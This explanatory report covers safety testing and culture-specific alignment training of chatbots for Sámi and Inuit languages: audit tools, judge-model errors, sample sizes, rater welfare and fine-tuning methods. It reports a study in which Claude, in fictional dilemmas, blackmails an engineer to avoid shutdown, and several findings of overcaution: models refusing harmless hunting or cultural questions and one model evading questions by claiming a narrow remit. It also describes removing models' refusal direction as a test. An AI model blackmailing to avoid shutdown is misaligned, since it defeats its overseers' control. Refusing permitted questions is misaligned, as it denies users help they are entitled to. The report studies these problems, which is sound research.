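Simula compared five models, including Borealis 4B, on 36 scenarios about healthcare, law, public services and Norwegian institutions. Some small models with high scores for language understanding had the most critical safety failures. Developers who work on Northern Sámi publish little besides translation scores, and Simula's result is a reason not to assume that a model that translates well is also a safe chatbot. Simula's descriptions of the test don't mention Sámi, and nothing suggests that any scenario is written in a Sámi language or concerns a topic such as a patient's right to a Sámi interpreter.

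Simula runs its tests with a free program, SimpleAudit, in which three language models have separate roles. The auditor plays a persistent user, the target answers, and the judge grades the conversation from 0 for a critical failure to 4 for no problem. For *N* scenarios with grades *s*,

score = 100 / (4N) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compares Borealis with Gemma 3, the Google model it is built on, using a Norwegian set of 36 scenarios. The largest Borealis model scored 43.7, against 37.6 for Gemma, and failed critically in 15.3 percent of cases, against 22.8 percent for Gemma. Borealis did better mainly on healthcare and public services, and the two scored about the same on scenarios about language.

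To check that the score reflects safety, Gautam and colleagues also tested copies of other models with the refusal direction removed. An ordinary model scored higher than its altered copy in 89 to 100 percent of paired comparisons when the auditor and judge were large enough. This check needs no human labels, so it would take little effort to repeat in Northern Sámi. But if the ordinary model rarely refuses in Sámi, removing the refusal direction will change little, and the check could fail even with a perfect judge.

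In *TryggLLM*, Touileb, Pedersen and Haugen (2026) present the first safety dataset for Norwegian. They translated two English datasets by hand and adapted the content to Norway. Four native speakers wrote prompts, two of them in Bokmål and the other two in Nynorsk. The researchers also graded the answers by hand and found 18 to 48 percent of them unsafe. A team of this size is conceivable for Northern Sámi.

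General tests of Norwegian are less useful. *NorEval* (2025), which the National Library of Norway uses to evaluate Borealis, has 24 datasets in Bokmål and Nynorsk. It uses English only for translation and includes neither Sámi nor a safety test.

The Sámi AI Lab's Sámi Understanding Benchmark is meant to cover language, culture and traditional knowledge. In late May 2026 it was a master's project "in its developmental phase", and the lab listed no results. It could help explain the results of a safety test, though it isn't one itself. If a model misses harmful requests in Sámi, its benchmark score would indicate whether it understood the language at all.

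### Choosing harms and writing prompts

A test starts with a list of harms. An English list is good enough for weapons, fraud and self-harm, but it leaves out harms its writers didn't know to ask about. Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026) had people write 801 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic for *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*. A quarter of the prompts concern Islam and Arab culture, which the team found poorly covered in global datasets. A Sámi list might include threats against a family's reindeer and posts claiming that the Sámi aren't indigenous. An Inuit list might include forged letters from officials and bad advice about sea ice. Agreeing on the list takes only a few hours, but people from several regions should take part.

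Translated prompts make it easy to compute a refusal gap because every request has an English counterpart, but translation can change a prompt's meaning. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) warn in *MM-EVAL*, a test of judge models, against machine-translating whole datasets, because a subtle error can make the original label wrong. If a request for a poison is mistranslated as a question about medicine, the test will wrongly record a failure when a model answers it.

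Prompts that speakers write themselves can include dialect, Norwegian loanwords and local situations. But they have no English counterpart, and a difference in tone could distort the comparison, as it may have done in Faruna's test. The best compromise is probably for a speaker to write each prompt in both Northern Sámi and Norwegian, in the same tone. There is little existing material to start from. When Samuel and colleagues removed duplicates and empty entries from a public collection of English–Sámi sentences for their translation test, only 53 examples remained.

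Raters who speak the language may also need help with specialist questions. They may see that an answer gives a dose of fever medicine without knowing that the dose is wrong. Scenarios in Simula's *SimpleAudit* can list the expected behavior, for example that the model should refer the user to a health professional but not refuse to discuss antibiotics in general. A nurse can write this list once, in Norwegian, and a rater without medical training can then check answers against it. The ready-made scenario sets include 1,000 questions from Ung.no, a Norwegian information service for young people, but nothing for Sámi.

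### Collecting answers

Collecting answers costs little in any language. Simula estimates 3 to 6 dollars for 24 scenarios of five turns each with OpenAI models, while local models need only computing time. Using syllabics would add only a few dollars.

Making the conversations realistic is harder. Simula's *State of AI in Norway* (2026) describes tests of 21 models in which the simulated user rephrased and insisted over several turns. Models often began with a correct answer and abandoned it under pressure, so single-question tests make them look safer than they are. When the user confidently insisted on something false, 85 to 92 percent of responses in the hardest medical cases were critical failures.

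SimpleAudit can be set to question the target model in another language, but an auditor that writes poor Northern Sámi may only confuse the target, which could then appear safe because it didn't understand the request. Even in Norwegian, the choice of auditor affects the comparison between two models more than the choice of judge does. Gautam and colleagues found that a weak auditor misses failures, while a very strong one lowers all the safer models' scores until they look alike.

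For tests in Sámi, speakers of the language should write the follow-up messages in advance, such as "my cousin is a nurse and says twice that much is fine". A fixed message can't respond to what the model has written, but it is in correct Sámi and is the same for every model.

### Grading with a judge model

Developers use judge models because they can grade thousands of answers overnight. For ASAS, trained people rated the answers of seven models on a four-point scale from safe to extremely unsafe. Abed and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge safety too. Its accuracy was about 50 percent, and it found only about 22 percent of the answers that people had marked unsafe.

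For most of the models, about half of the answers were unsafe. If the accuracy figure refers to plain safe-or-unsafe verdicts, 100 typical answers would be divided roughly like this:

| | GPT-4o: unsafe | GPT-4o: safe |
|---|---|---|
| People: unsafe | 11 | 39 |
| People: safe | 11 | 39 |

GPT-4o would then have flagged safe answers as often as unsafe ones, so its verdicts would not have helped tell them apart. The measured failure rate would also have been 22 percent instead of 50.

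A judge's errors can be corrected if they are known. Let *m* be the failure rate that the judge reports, *c* the share of unsafe answers it catches and *f* the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. The true failure rate is then

p = (m − f) / (c − f)

If a judge catches 90 percent of unsafe answers (*c*), wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones (*f*) and flags 42 percent of all answers, the true failure rate is (0.42 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 40 percent. For the judge in the table, *c* and *f* are equal, so the formula divides by zero and no correction is possible. Only speakers of Northern Sámi can measure *c* and *f* in that language.

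Current models are probably better judges of Arabic than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers and far more text than any Arctic language. In a more recent test in Norwegian, Gautam and colleagues compared local judge models with GPT-5. Of the failures that GPT-5 had rated severe, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44 percent as minor or harmless. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10 percent, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4 percent when it judged them again. No person graded the conversations, so these figures don't count mistakes that GPT-5 shares with the other judges.

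Son and colleagues tested twelve evaluators on pairs of answers to dangerous requests in ten languages. Each pair contained a safe refusal and a harmful answer. GPT-4o preferred the refusal in 37.6 percent of pairs, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, while the best evaluator preferred it in 81.7 percent. The harmful answers were machine-translated and less fluent than the refusals, so good style can't explain why GPT-4o preferred them. It may have rewarded answers that looked helpful.

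In another part of the study, judges scored the same reading exercise in 122 languages, once intact and once with its parts shuffled into nonsense. In languages with less text, they tended to score the intact version lower and the shuffled one higher. A judge that can hardly tell good text from bad shrinks the difference between two chatbots' scores, whereas one that is equally strict with both leaves it unchanged. Two chatbots could therefore get similar scores in Inuktitut even if one is much safer.

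### Grading a translation of the answers

A grader who doesn't read Northern Sámi can use a program to translate the answers into English, then grade the translations. This hides errors because translation programs are built to produce fluent text. A garbled answer about fever medicine may become a clear English sentence, and the grader will mark it as usable even though a Sámi parent couldn't follow the original.

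A translation error can also hide an error in the answer. Suppose a chatbot has wrongly learned to use the Sámi word for "tablespoon" when it means "teaspoon". A parent who follows its advice gives three times the right dose. If the same model, or one trained on the same text, translates the answer into English, it may turn the word back into "teaspoon", so the grader sees correct advice.

A translation can also drop a "not" and make a safe warning look dangerous. A machine translator from a different company is less likely to share the chatbot's mistakes but will still smooth over bad grammar. A rule-based translator would usually leave an invented word as it is, so the grader would at least notice it. How common these problems are in Northern Sámi is unknown. Speakers could find out by grading 100 answers directly while other people grade translations of the same answers.

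### What a small number of prompts can show

If a model fails on a share *p* of *n* prompts, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is widest at a failure rate of 50 percent. If the model never fails in n tests, a different formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives the highest plausible true failure rate.

| Prompts | Margin at a 50% failure rate | Highest plausible rate after no failures |
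|---|---|---|
| 14 | ±26 points | 19% |
| 36 | ±16 points | 8% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.7% |

With 36 prompts, if the measured failure rate is 50 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from 34 to 66 percent. This range assumes the prompts are a random sample of what people ask, so the real uncertainty is larger for a hand-picked set.

A test that runs 36 prompts ten times each still covers only 36 prompts, but the repetition reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers. That effect can be considerable. In a Norwegian trial with eight scenarios, the score from a single run of an ordinary model was typically 8.3 points away from its ten-run average.

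Using the same prompts in both languages makes a comparison more precise. Suppose a model fails on 40 of 100 prompts in both Sámi and Norwegian, on 15 only in Sámi, and on 5 only in Norwegian. Its failure rate is 10 points higher in Sámi, with a margin of error of about ±9 points. With a different set of 100 prompts in each language, the margin would be about ±14 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

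### A feasible test for Northern Sámi

This plan relies on estimates, since nobody seems to have timed this work in Sámi. Two speakers write 100 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones that resemble them, each in Northern Sámi and Norwegian. They add two follow-up messages to 30 of the prompts. Three models answer every prompt, which gives 450 conversations in Sámi. Three other speakers grade the conversations, so that nobody grades answers to their own prompts. Two of them read each conversation, and the third settles disagreements, in an estimated one conversation in five.

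| Work | Assumption | Speaker hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the harms | 5 people, 2 hours | 10 |
| Write the prompts in both languages | 150 prompts, 15 minutes | 37.5 |
| Check each other's prompts | 150 prompts, 4 minutes | 10 |
| Write the follow-ups | 60 messages, 5 minutes | 5 |
| Practice grading | 3 people, 4 hours | 12 |
| Grade first answers | 900 readings, 3 minutes | 45 |
| Grade the longer conversations | 180 readings, 4 extra minutes | 12 |
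| Settle disagreements | 90 readings, 3 minutes | 4.5 |
| Total | | 136 |

At the 227 kroner an hour that NorEval paid a linguistics student, this would cost about 31,000 kroner. Twice that rate is fairer for experienced speakers and would bring the cost to about 62,000 kroner, somewhat more than the Norwegian Sámi Parliament gave toward the 2026 translation competition. People who read only Norwegian can grade the Norwegian answers, so grading those takes none of the Sámi speakers' time.

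Raters would mark refusals, harmful help and unusable answers separately and report how often they agreed. NorEval had three people answer each question in five of its datasets, and their votes matched the majority 86 to 98 percent of the time. All twelve of its volunteers were native speakers with degrees and a background in language technology. A Sámi project would probably struggle to find even three raters with those qualifications.

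One hundred harmful prompts are enough to detect refusal gaps as large as those in the Somali test, but not a gap of five percentage points. They are also too few to estimate separate refusal rates for seven kinds of harm, because each kind would have only about 14 prompts.

Each further model would take about 20 hours to grade, which is manageable for one or two models a year but not for every release. A judge model could help if testing it on the 450 graded answers shows that it works in Sámi. If 50 of those answers were harmful and the judge caught 40, its estimated catch rate would be 80 percent, give or take 11 points. Speakers would still have to check a sample of every new model's answers, because the judge may miss kinds of failure that earlier models didn't produce.

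For Inuktitut, the same plan would need prompts in both syllabics and Latin letters. Testing one of the three models in both scripts would add about 20 hours. Raters from different dialect areas may disagree about whether an answer is understandable, and the results should show this disagreement rather than only an average.

The plan is too large for Skolt or Inari Sámi, because five suitable people may not be available. A test of thirty prompts would estimate the failure rate poorly, with a margin of error of up to ±18 percentage points. It could still reveal that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and one such answer would justify warning users.

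### Published or private questions

If the questions are public, other speakers can find mistakes in them and other researchers can repeat the test. Gautam and colleagues publish their scenarios and raw records for this reason. But developers may train on the questions, deliberately or because a crawler copied them. With only 150 test prompts in the whole language, a model could then pass by memorizing them.

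A Sámi or Inuit body could keep the questions private, which would also fit the CARE and SODA principles. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* explains that organizations can run SimpleAudit on their own machines, so that all prompts and answers stay there. This works for open-weight models. With a closed-weight model like ChatGPT, every question goes to the company's servers, so the questions are private only until they are first used, unless the company agrees in writing not to keep them or train on them.

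Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds a private test. The Sámi AI Lab has the expertise, but it also builds AI tools, so it shouldn't be the only one to grade them. The Sámi University of Applied Sciences or a committee appointed by the Sámi Parliament could hold the questions and let a few outside researchers inspect them under an agreement. Before testing, the holder could also publish a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file, to prove that it didn't alter the questions after seeing the answers.

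A mix of public and private prompts seems best. The body could publish 50 prompts with the grading rules, so that other people can judge the quality of the test, and keep another 100 private, replacing some of those each year. If a model did much better on the public prompts than on equally difficult private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

### The burden on raters

In the plan above, each rater would read about 200 answers to harmful requests, some containing working instructions or abuse aimed at the rater's own people. Abed and colleagues gave their raters content warnings and let them opt out of categories such as self-harm, hate speech and violence. Both measures are easy to copy, but opting out causes more problems in a language with few speakers. If one of three raters declines to read about suicide, nobody is left to settle disagreements between the other two.

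Prompts about suicide need particular care because rates among Inuit in Canada are several times the national average, and a rater in a small town is likely to know a family that has lost someone. Before assigning any work, organizers should ask raters privately whether they are willing to judge these answers, and should pay those who decline the same. If too few agree, it is better to test fewer prompts on suicide than to press anyone. A health worker who speaks the language could review the answers, with access to support and a daily limit on hours.

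Software can reduce the amount people have to read. Once a speaker has approved a model's standard refusal, a program can set aside every answer that matches it exactly. It shouldn't set aside answers that add text after the refusal, because a model may refuse in the first sentence and help in the second. Raters can also stop reading as soon as an answer is clearly harmful, unless they still need to judge its language.

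Raters, like moderators, may face pressure from people they know, so the organizers should leave raters' names out of the published results. In a language with a few hundred speakers, readers may guess the names anyway. Publishing only the combined grades would make it harder to trace a grade to one person.

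## Training a model to fit Sámi and Inuit norms

Safety tests usually judge answers by the standards of English-speaking raters. A Sámi or Inuit user may want something different, such as a direct answer about killing a seal, more care with another family's song, or a crisis line that answers in Greenlandic. Developers could train a model to meet these preferences, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment for a Sámi or Inuit community. The norms below come mostly from Sámi and Inuit authors and institutions. The evidence on training comes from Hausa, multilingual datasets and English, so applying it to the Arctic is an inference.

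### Hunting, herding and guns

In Nunavut, someone who asks where to shoot a seal is usually hunting for food. A chatbot that adds a lecture on cruelty to its answer sides with campaigners against sealing. The Inuk filmmaker Alethea Arnaquq-Baril argues in the documentary *Angry Inuk* (2016) that such campaigns and the EU's ban on seal products impoverished Inuit, even though the ban exempts their hunt.

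Inuit hunting norms are well documented because Nunavut's Wildlife Act lists them. Under these norms, hunters should take only what they need, waste nothing, bear no malice toward animals and avoid causing them unnecessary suffering. By that standard, the humane response is to give accurate advice on how to kill an animal quickly. People disagree more about particular cases. Many elders object to catch-and-release fishing because they see it as playing with animals, but some Inuit guides sell it to visitors.

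Reindeer herders may ask how to kill an animal and keep the blood for cooking. A good answer covers the technique and the law, which in Norway requires stunning the animal first. Herders consider it rude to ask how many reindeer someone owns, much like asking how much money they have in the bank. To help work out winter feed without asking for the herd size, a chatbot can give the amount per animal and let the herder multiply.

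Questions about guns need similar care. Canadian law lets a child who must hunt to support the family hold a firearms licence, so a parent who asks how to teach a ten-year-old to shoot may be asking an ordinary question.

No published test seems to measure how often models refuse harmless questions about hunting. The nearest evidence is *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test in English and African languages. Models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts, perhaps because they reacted to alarming words instead of the meaning of the sentence. Refusals were about as common in English as in the African languages, so a hunter who switches to English may not get a better answer. The harmless prompts were probably designed to resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate for everyday hunting questions could be much lower.

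*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether 21 models know how far a cultural norm applies. Claude Haiku 4.5 evaded about 20 percent of the questions, often explaining that it was only for software and technical work, and in one answer it recommended asking a cultural anthropologist. Each of the other 20 models evaded at most 0.9 percent of the questions but gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of them.

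### Songs, designs and crises

A joik is a Sámi chant that evokes a person, an animal or a place. The Sámi legal scholar and joiker Ánde Somby has written that a personal joik belongs to the person it evokes, not to its maker. Copyright law would usually give ownership to the maker. If someone asks a chatbot to reproduce a neighbor's joik for an advertisement, a good answer would explain this difference and suggest asking the neighbor. Sámi people disagree about other uses, such as joiking in church, which has divided congregations for decades.

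Designs can be just as personal. In 2015 Salome Awa, an Inuk radio producer, discovered that the London fashion label KTZ had copied the parka of her great-grandfather, a shaman, for an expensive sweater. KTZ apologized and withdrew the sweater. An image model could produce the same design in seconds for anyone who asks. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the Sámi Parliament in Finland asked tourism companies not to use imitation *gákti*, the traditional Sámi dress. Sámi designers themselves disagree about how freely they may alter their own tradition.

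A model should therefore distinguish between describing joik or dress and reproducing it. It should answer a pupil who asks what the bands on a *gákti* mean, because refusing every such question would hide the culture from the people who want to learn it.

Crisis support depends on local services as well as norms. A typical chatbot tells a suicidal user to call the emergency number, go to a hospital or see a therapist. Nunavut has one hospital, in Iqaluit, and for many years it had no 911 service. Most communities have a health center with nurses, but some residents may not want to confide in a nurse who is a relative. The Kamatsiaqtut Help Line in Nunavut and Tusaannga in Greenland let callers talk to someone outside their village. Because telephone numbers change, developers should have the chatbot take them from a list that a local health service keeps up to date instead of training them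 into the model.

Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami's 2016 suicide prevention strategy includes cultural continuity and access to mental health services among its priorities. A chatbot could give a suicidal user a crisis line number and also ask whether there is an elder or relative they trust. If the user has a rifle at home, the chatbot should suggest that someone else keep it for now, even where owning a rifle is normal.

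How directly a Sámi chatbot should speak about suicide is harder to settle. An indirect opening may suit some users, but the chatbot still has to ask plainly whether the person is thinking of suicide. The Sámi researcher Berit Andersdatter Bongo's 2012 doctoral thesis has a title that means "Sámi don't talk about health and illness", which might lead a developer to have the chatbot only hint at the subject. But in 2017 Bodil Hansen Blix and Torunn Hamran found that health workers in northern Norway thought families seldom sought help because Sámi take care of their own. Blix and Hamran warned that this belief could hide other obstacles.

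The style of a refusal can also vary by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that in Farsi, models often explained first and declined later, or offered a legal alternative without ever saying no. Farsi speakers may consider a blunt refusal impolite, which could explain this pattern. The judge model missed refusals that didn't come at the beginning of an answer. Speakers of Inuktitut or Sámi should write the example refusals for training, and graders need to know what a polite refusal looks like in those languages.

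### One request, three kinds of training data

A hunter might ask in Inuktitut how to kill a seal quickly at its breathing hole, and whether a ten-year-old can help butcher it. Developers can turn the norm behind a good answer into training data in three ways.

Developers can ask an experienced hunter to write an example answer, which might explain where to aim, how to secure a seal before it sinks, and which cuts a child can make with an adult nearby. They then train the model to predict that answer token by token, using the same loss as in continued training but counting only the answer's tokens. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches content and wording together, but someone has to write every answer.

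Ranked pairs take less writing. The model produces two answers, one with practical advice and one with a lecture on animal cruelty, and the hunter picks the better one. A common method for learning from such choices is direct preference optimization, or DPO. If *y⁺* is the preferred answer, *y⁻* the other one, and *P₀* the model before this training, then

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x))])

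Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls when the model favors the hunter's choice more than it did before, but it depends only on the difference between the two terms. If the first term rises by 2 and the second falls by 3, the difference is 5. If the first falls by 10 and the second by 15, the difference is also 5, but the model has become less likely to write the good answer, which matters in a language that it barely writes.

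The last method starts from written principles, such as those in Nunavut's Wildlife Act. A strong model invents situations where they matter, such as a cousin wanting to shoot at a distant seal that would probably sink. The model drafts an answer, compares it with the principle about waste and suffering, and rewrites it to explain why the cousin should wait. Developers then train on these answers, on documents that explain the principles, or on both. If this works, the model will also answer the original question well, even though no training example mentioned breathing holes or children.

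### What small datasets have achieved

The closest experiment with a low-resource language used Hausa, which has many millions of speakers. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset. People then corrected 3,000 of the translations by fixing the grammar, restoring harmful meanings that the translation had softened, adjusting the formality and replacing Western organizations with local ones.

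The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on the example answers, then trained some versions further on ranked pairs. Google's Gemini graded the models' responses to 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests. Refusal quality is scored from 0 to 1.

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in Hausa | 9.6% | 25.6% | 0.02 |
| 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 0.24 |
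| The same, then ranked pairs | 11.0% | 25.5% | 0.02 |
| All 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 0.35 |
| The same, then ranked pairs | 11.0% | 23.5% | 0.04 |

After training on example answers, the model refused in better Hausa but also refused many harmless requests. One version declined to name the emir of Kano. Training on ranked pairs of answers removed most of these false refusals, but also nearly all of the gain in quality. Gemini rated every answer to a harmful request as safe, including those from the untrained model, which mostly couldn't write coherent Hausa. The experiment therefore can't show whether training prevented any harm.

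The helpfulness figures are also doubtful. A partial answer counts as half, so a model that refuses 9.6 percent of harmless requests should score at least 45 percent, not 25.6. Gemini also graded leniently. When a user asked about *dahu*, a millet dish, one model described an animal care organization, and Gemini rated the answer helpful and of high quality. The direction of the trade-off between fluent refusals and false refusals is more credible than the exact numbers.

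Lemofouet and colleagues also dropped four categories of harm they considered irrelevant in Hausa communities, including animal abuse and privacy violations. An Inuit team could keep the animal abuse category and define it by the Wildlife Act, so that the model still treats tormenting an animal as harmful. The team would probably want to keep the privacy category too.

Templates can produce far more data. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used language models to turn 2,500 English requests into templates by removing the harmful words, translate the templates into 43 other languages and fill the gaps. A gap can take a harmful phrase, a local name or something harmless. For example, "What is the fastest way to kill a ___?" could end in "neighbor" or "seal". Training on both versions teaches a model to respond to what the question is about rather than to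 the word "kill".

The resulting collection contained more than a million prompts. The researchers trained four small chat models on part of it, first on example answers and then on ranked pairs. The table gives percentages before and after both steps.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | School math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
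| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All four models became safer. Both Apertus models also refused fewer harmless requests, but Olmo refused seven times as many as before. The loss in math is also a safety problem, since a child's dose of fever medicine has to be calculated from body weight. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of the general training examples they mixed in contributed to the damage, so a better mix might reduce it.

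Labels made by a model also need checking. Native or fluent speakers of eleven languages agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones, partly because some softened requests still read as harmful. Some of the refusals in the table may therefore have been right.

The most encouraging result for Arctic languages is that safety improved almost as much in languages left out of the training. An older experiment had a similar result. *MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) trained a Llama 2 model in six languages to refuse harmful requests even when its activations were disturbed to provoke harmful answers. Harmful answers fell from 5.9 to 0.1 percent in Greek and from 5.8 to 0.4 percent in Vietnamese, neither of which was in the training. This version used ordinary English chat examples to preserve the model's abilities. A version with chat examples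 machine-translated into several languages was less safe in most of them, perhaps because many of the translations were nonsense. A Sámi project would probably do better with good Norwegian examples than with thousands of bad Sámi ones. But Greek and Vietnamese have far more text than Inari Sámi, and speakers of most languages share the norm of refusing to help with a bomb. Neither study shows that a model can use examples in another language to work out who owns a joik.

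### Teaching reasons instead of answers

The strongest evidence for teaching principles comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of fictional dilemmas in which Claude could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behavior only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the examples also included good reasons for the behavior, and to about 1 percent with about 85 million tokens of such data.

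Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations achieved the same improvement. In each conversation, a user faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives advice that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should think and act. The crucial step was having Claude compare each draft answer with the relevant part of the constitution and then rewrite the answer. Without this step, the rate of bad behavior was 19 percent.

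Three million tokens is a small amount of text for a laboratory, but with the tokenizers discussed earlier it would be between 1.1 and 1.6 million words of Northern Sámi, roughly as much as all the Skolt Sámi text that Norway's national library has collected. A speaker would need around 100 hours to read it once. The model could write the conversations in Norwegian or English instead, and speakers could correct a sample. But no model has as much information about joik as Claude already had about the ethical ideas in its constitution.

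Kutasov and colleagues found that a model learned the content of the constitution better from texts that resembled ordinary documents than from chat examples. Training on such documents, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a related study that Anthropic describes, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), teaching models their written principles improved how they generalized from later training. Explanations by Sámi writers might therefore teach a model Sámi norms better than the same number of sample chats.

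Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training directly on the test dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Their better methods are exceptions that took many attempts to find, and a Sámi project can't count on finding one on the first try. It should leave some subjects out of training, for example by training on seals and reindeer and testing on whales.

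### Too few examples

The Hausa model trained on 3,000 examples refused 40 percent of harmless requests, which suggests that a few hundred example answers won't be enough. At the 15 minutes per item assumed for the Northern Sámi test, writing 3,000 examples would take 750 hours, more than five times as long as the whole test.

Fewer examples may be needed if the model first writes a short explanation of its decision. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work in which as few as 1,000 examples improved safety in low-resource languages with this method. Writing 1,000 examples would take 250 hours. Templates would help less in Inuktitut than in English, because the blank to be filled is often part of a word, like the part meaning "caribou" in *tuktuliaqsimajut*, "they are out caribou hunting". A speaker or a grammar program would have to check the filled templates.

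### Whose culture, and from when

The pipeline filled its templates with local names using what Neuwinger and colleagues call cultural cards, which summarize each language's groups, events and institutions. One language model wrote the cards and another checked them. The researchers reviewed by hand only the cards for a few languages they knew. If a model-written card for South Sámi reflected an outsider's idea of Sámi life, the pipeline could repeat that idea in thousands of training examples.

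Model outputs about traditional customs are often out of date. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) tested models on Indonesian customs, including the slaughter of pigs in Papua. The models correctly linked cooking with hot stones to Papua, but wrongly inferred from the tradition that people share the pork with relatives and neighbors. People sell the pigs at markets by the kilogram. A model could similarly infer that Inuit always give seal meat away, although hunters also sell country food in shops and on Facebook.

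A norm that people used to settle in conversation becomes more rigid once a chatbot repeats it to every teenager. Speakers can reduce this risk, though not remove it, by writing the statement of principles themselves and giving each norm a place and a date, for example "Kautokeino, 2026". A statement of principles is also easier to revise than thousands of examples.

Elders and young people may also want different answers, and the training can exaggerate the majority's view. If 60 percent of raters prefer answer A and 40 percent answer B, the DPO loss is lowest when

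β × (difference between the two log terms) = log(0.6 / 0.4)

With β at 0.1, a common value, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the model would now choose A more than 98 percent of the time and would rarely give the minority's answer.

Developers can avoid this by leaving divided votes out of the ranked pairs. Where people disagree about joiking in church, the raters could write one answer together that explains both views and suggests asking the local congregation. The raters need to include elders, but also people in their twenties, who will probably use the chatbot more.

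### When a norm conflicts with a user's safety

In 2016, eleven people from Tysfjord, a Norwegian municipality with a large Lule Sámi population, told a newspaper about sexual abuse and the silence around it. Police later identified 151 cases. A chatbot trained to encourage people to keep problems within the family could have sent a victim to the relatives who were protecting the abuser.

Someone in danger should always get the facts needed to reach safety, including how to contact the police, a shelter or a doctor outside the community. Local norms can affect the tone and order of the advice, but not whether the user gets it. The same applies to a gay teenager whose congregation condemns homosexuality, or to a woman who asks about contraception against her husband's wishes.

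The victims in Tysfjord who broke the silence belonged to the community too, which weakens the objection that this approach puts the developer's values above the community's, the very thing culturally specific training should prevent. Article 34 of the UN declaration on indigenous rights also protects indigenous customs only "in accordance with international human rights standards". The harder cases concern adults who endanger only themselves, such as a hunter who wants to cross thin spring ice. In these cases the model should give a clear warning and then the practical advice, since the hunter may well know the ice better.

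### Who could do the training

A large laboratory has the best models, and the principles method depends on a model that can rewrite answers well. The laboratory could also add Sámi or Inuit documents to its next training run at little extra cost, and every user of its chatbot would benefit. But outsiders couldn't see how it had used the documents, and it could drop them from the next version without telling anyone. It would also have to divide its attention between the norms of 20,000 speakers and those of much larger groups.

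The National Library of Norway has an open-weight model, Sámi text and a method for permanently training a written instruction into a model. It could apply that method to principles written by Sámi authors. After generations of forced assimilation, many Sámi would distrust a Norwegian state institution deciding what a model treats as proper Sámi behavior, so a Sámi body should make the final decision on the principles. Inuit in Canada would need another partner, and the obvious candidate is the Government of Nunavut, which is adapting open-weight models to Inuktitut with Microsoft.

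A community has the most control when it runs an open model itself. The Hausa team trained its 7-billion-parameter model on two data-center graphics processors, which a university can rent. The Sámi AI Lab has trained adapters for images, but its website shows none for a chatbot. The lab promises that its tools will be "strictly aligned with Sámi ethical norms and values" but doesn't list these norms. Without a list, nobody can train a model on them or check the result. The lab could ask young people what the list should contain at the AI workshops it runs for schools and for students of Sámi handicraft.

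This option relies on small models, which write poor Sámi and easily lose other abilities. The community would also have to repeat the training whenever it moved to a better model. It makes more sense for Sámi or Inuit authors to write the principles and judge the answers, and for a library or company to do the training under a contract that gives those authors a veto over the release.

Anyone considering this training could first put two pages of principles into the system prompt of an existing chatbot and ask it a hundred questions about seals, joik and rifles. If the answers are already good, training would add cost and a risk of new refusals for little benefit. If the model ignores some of the principles, it is worth writing training examples for those.
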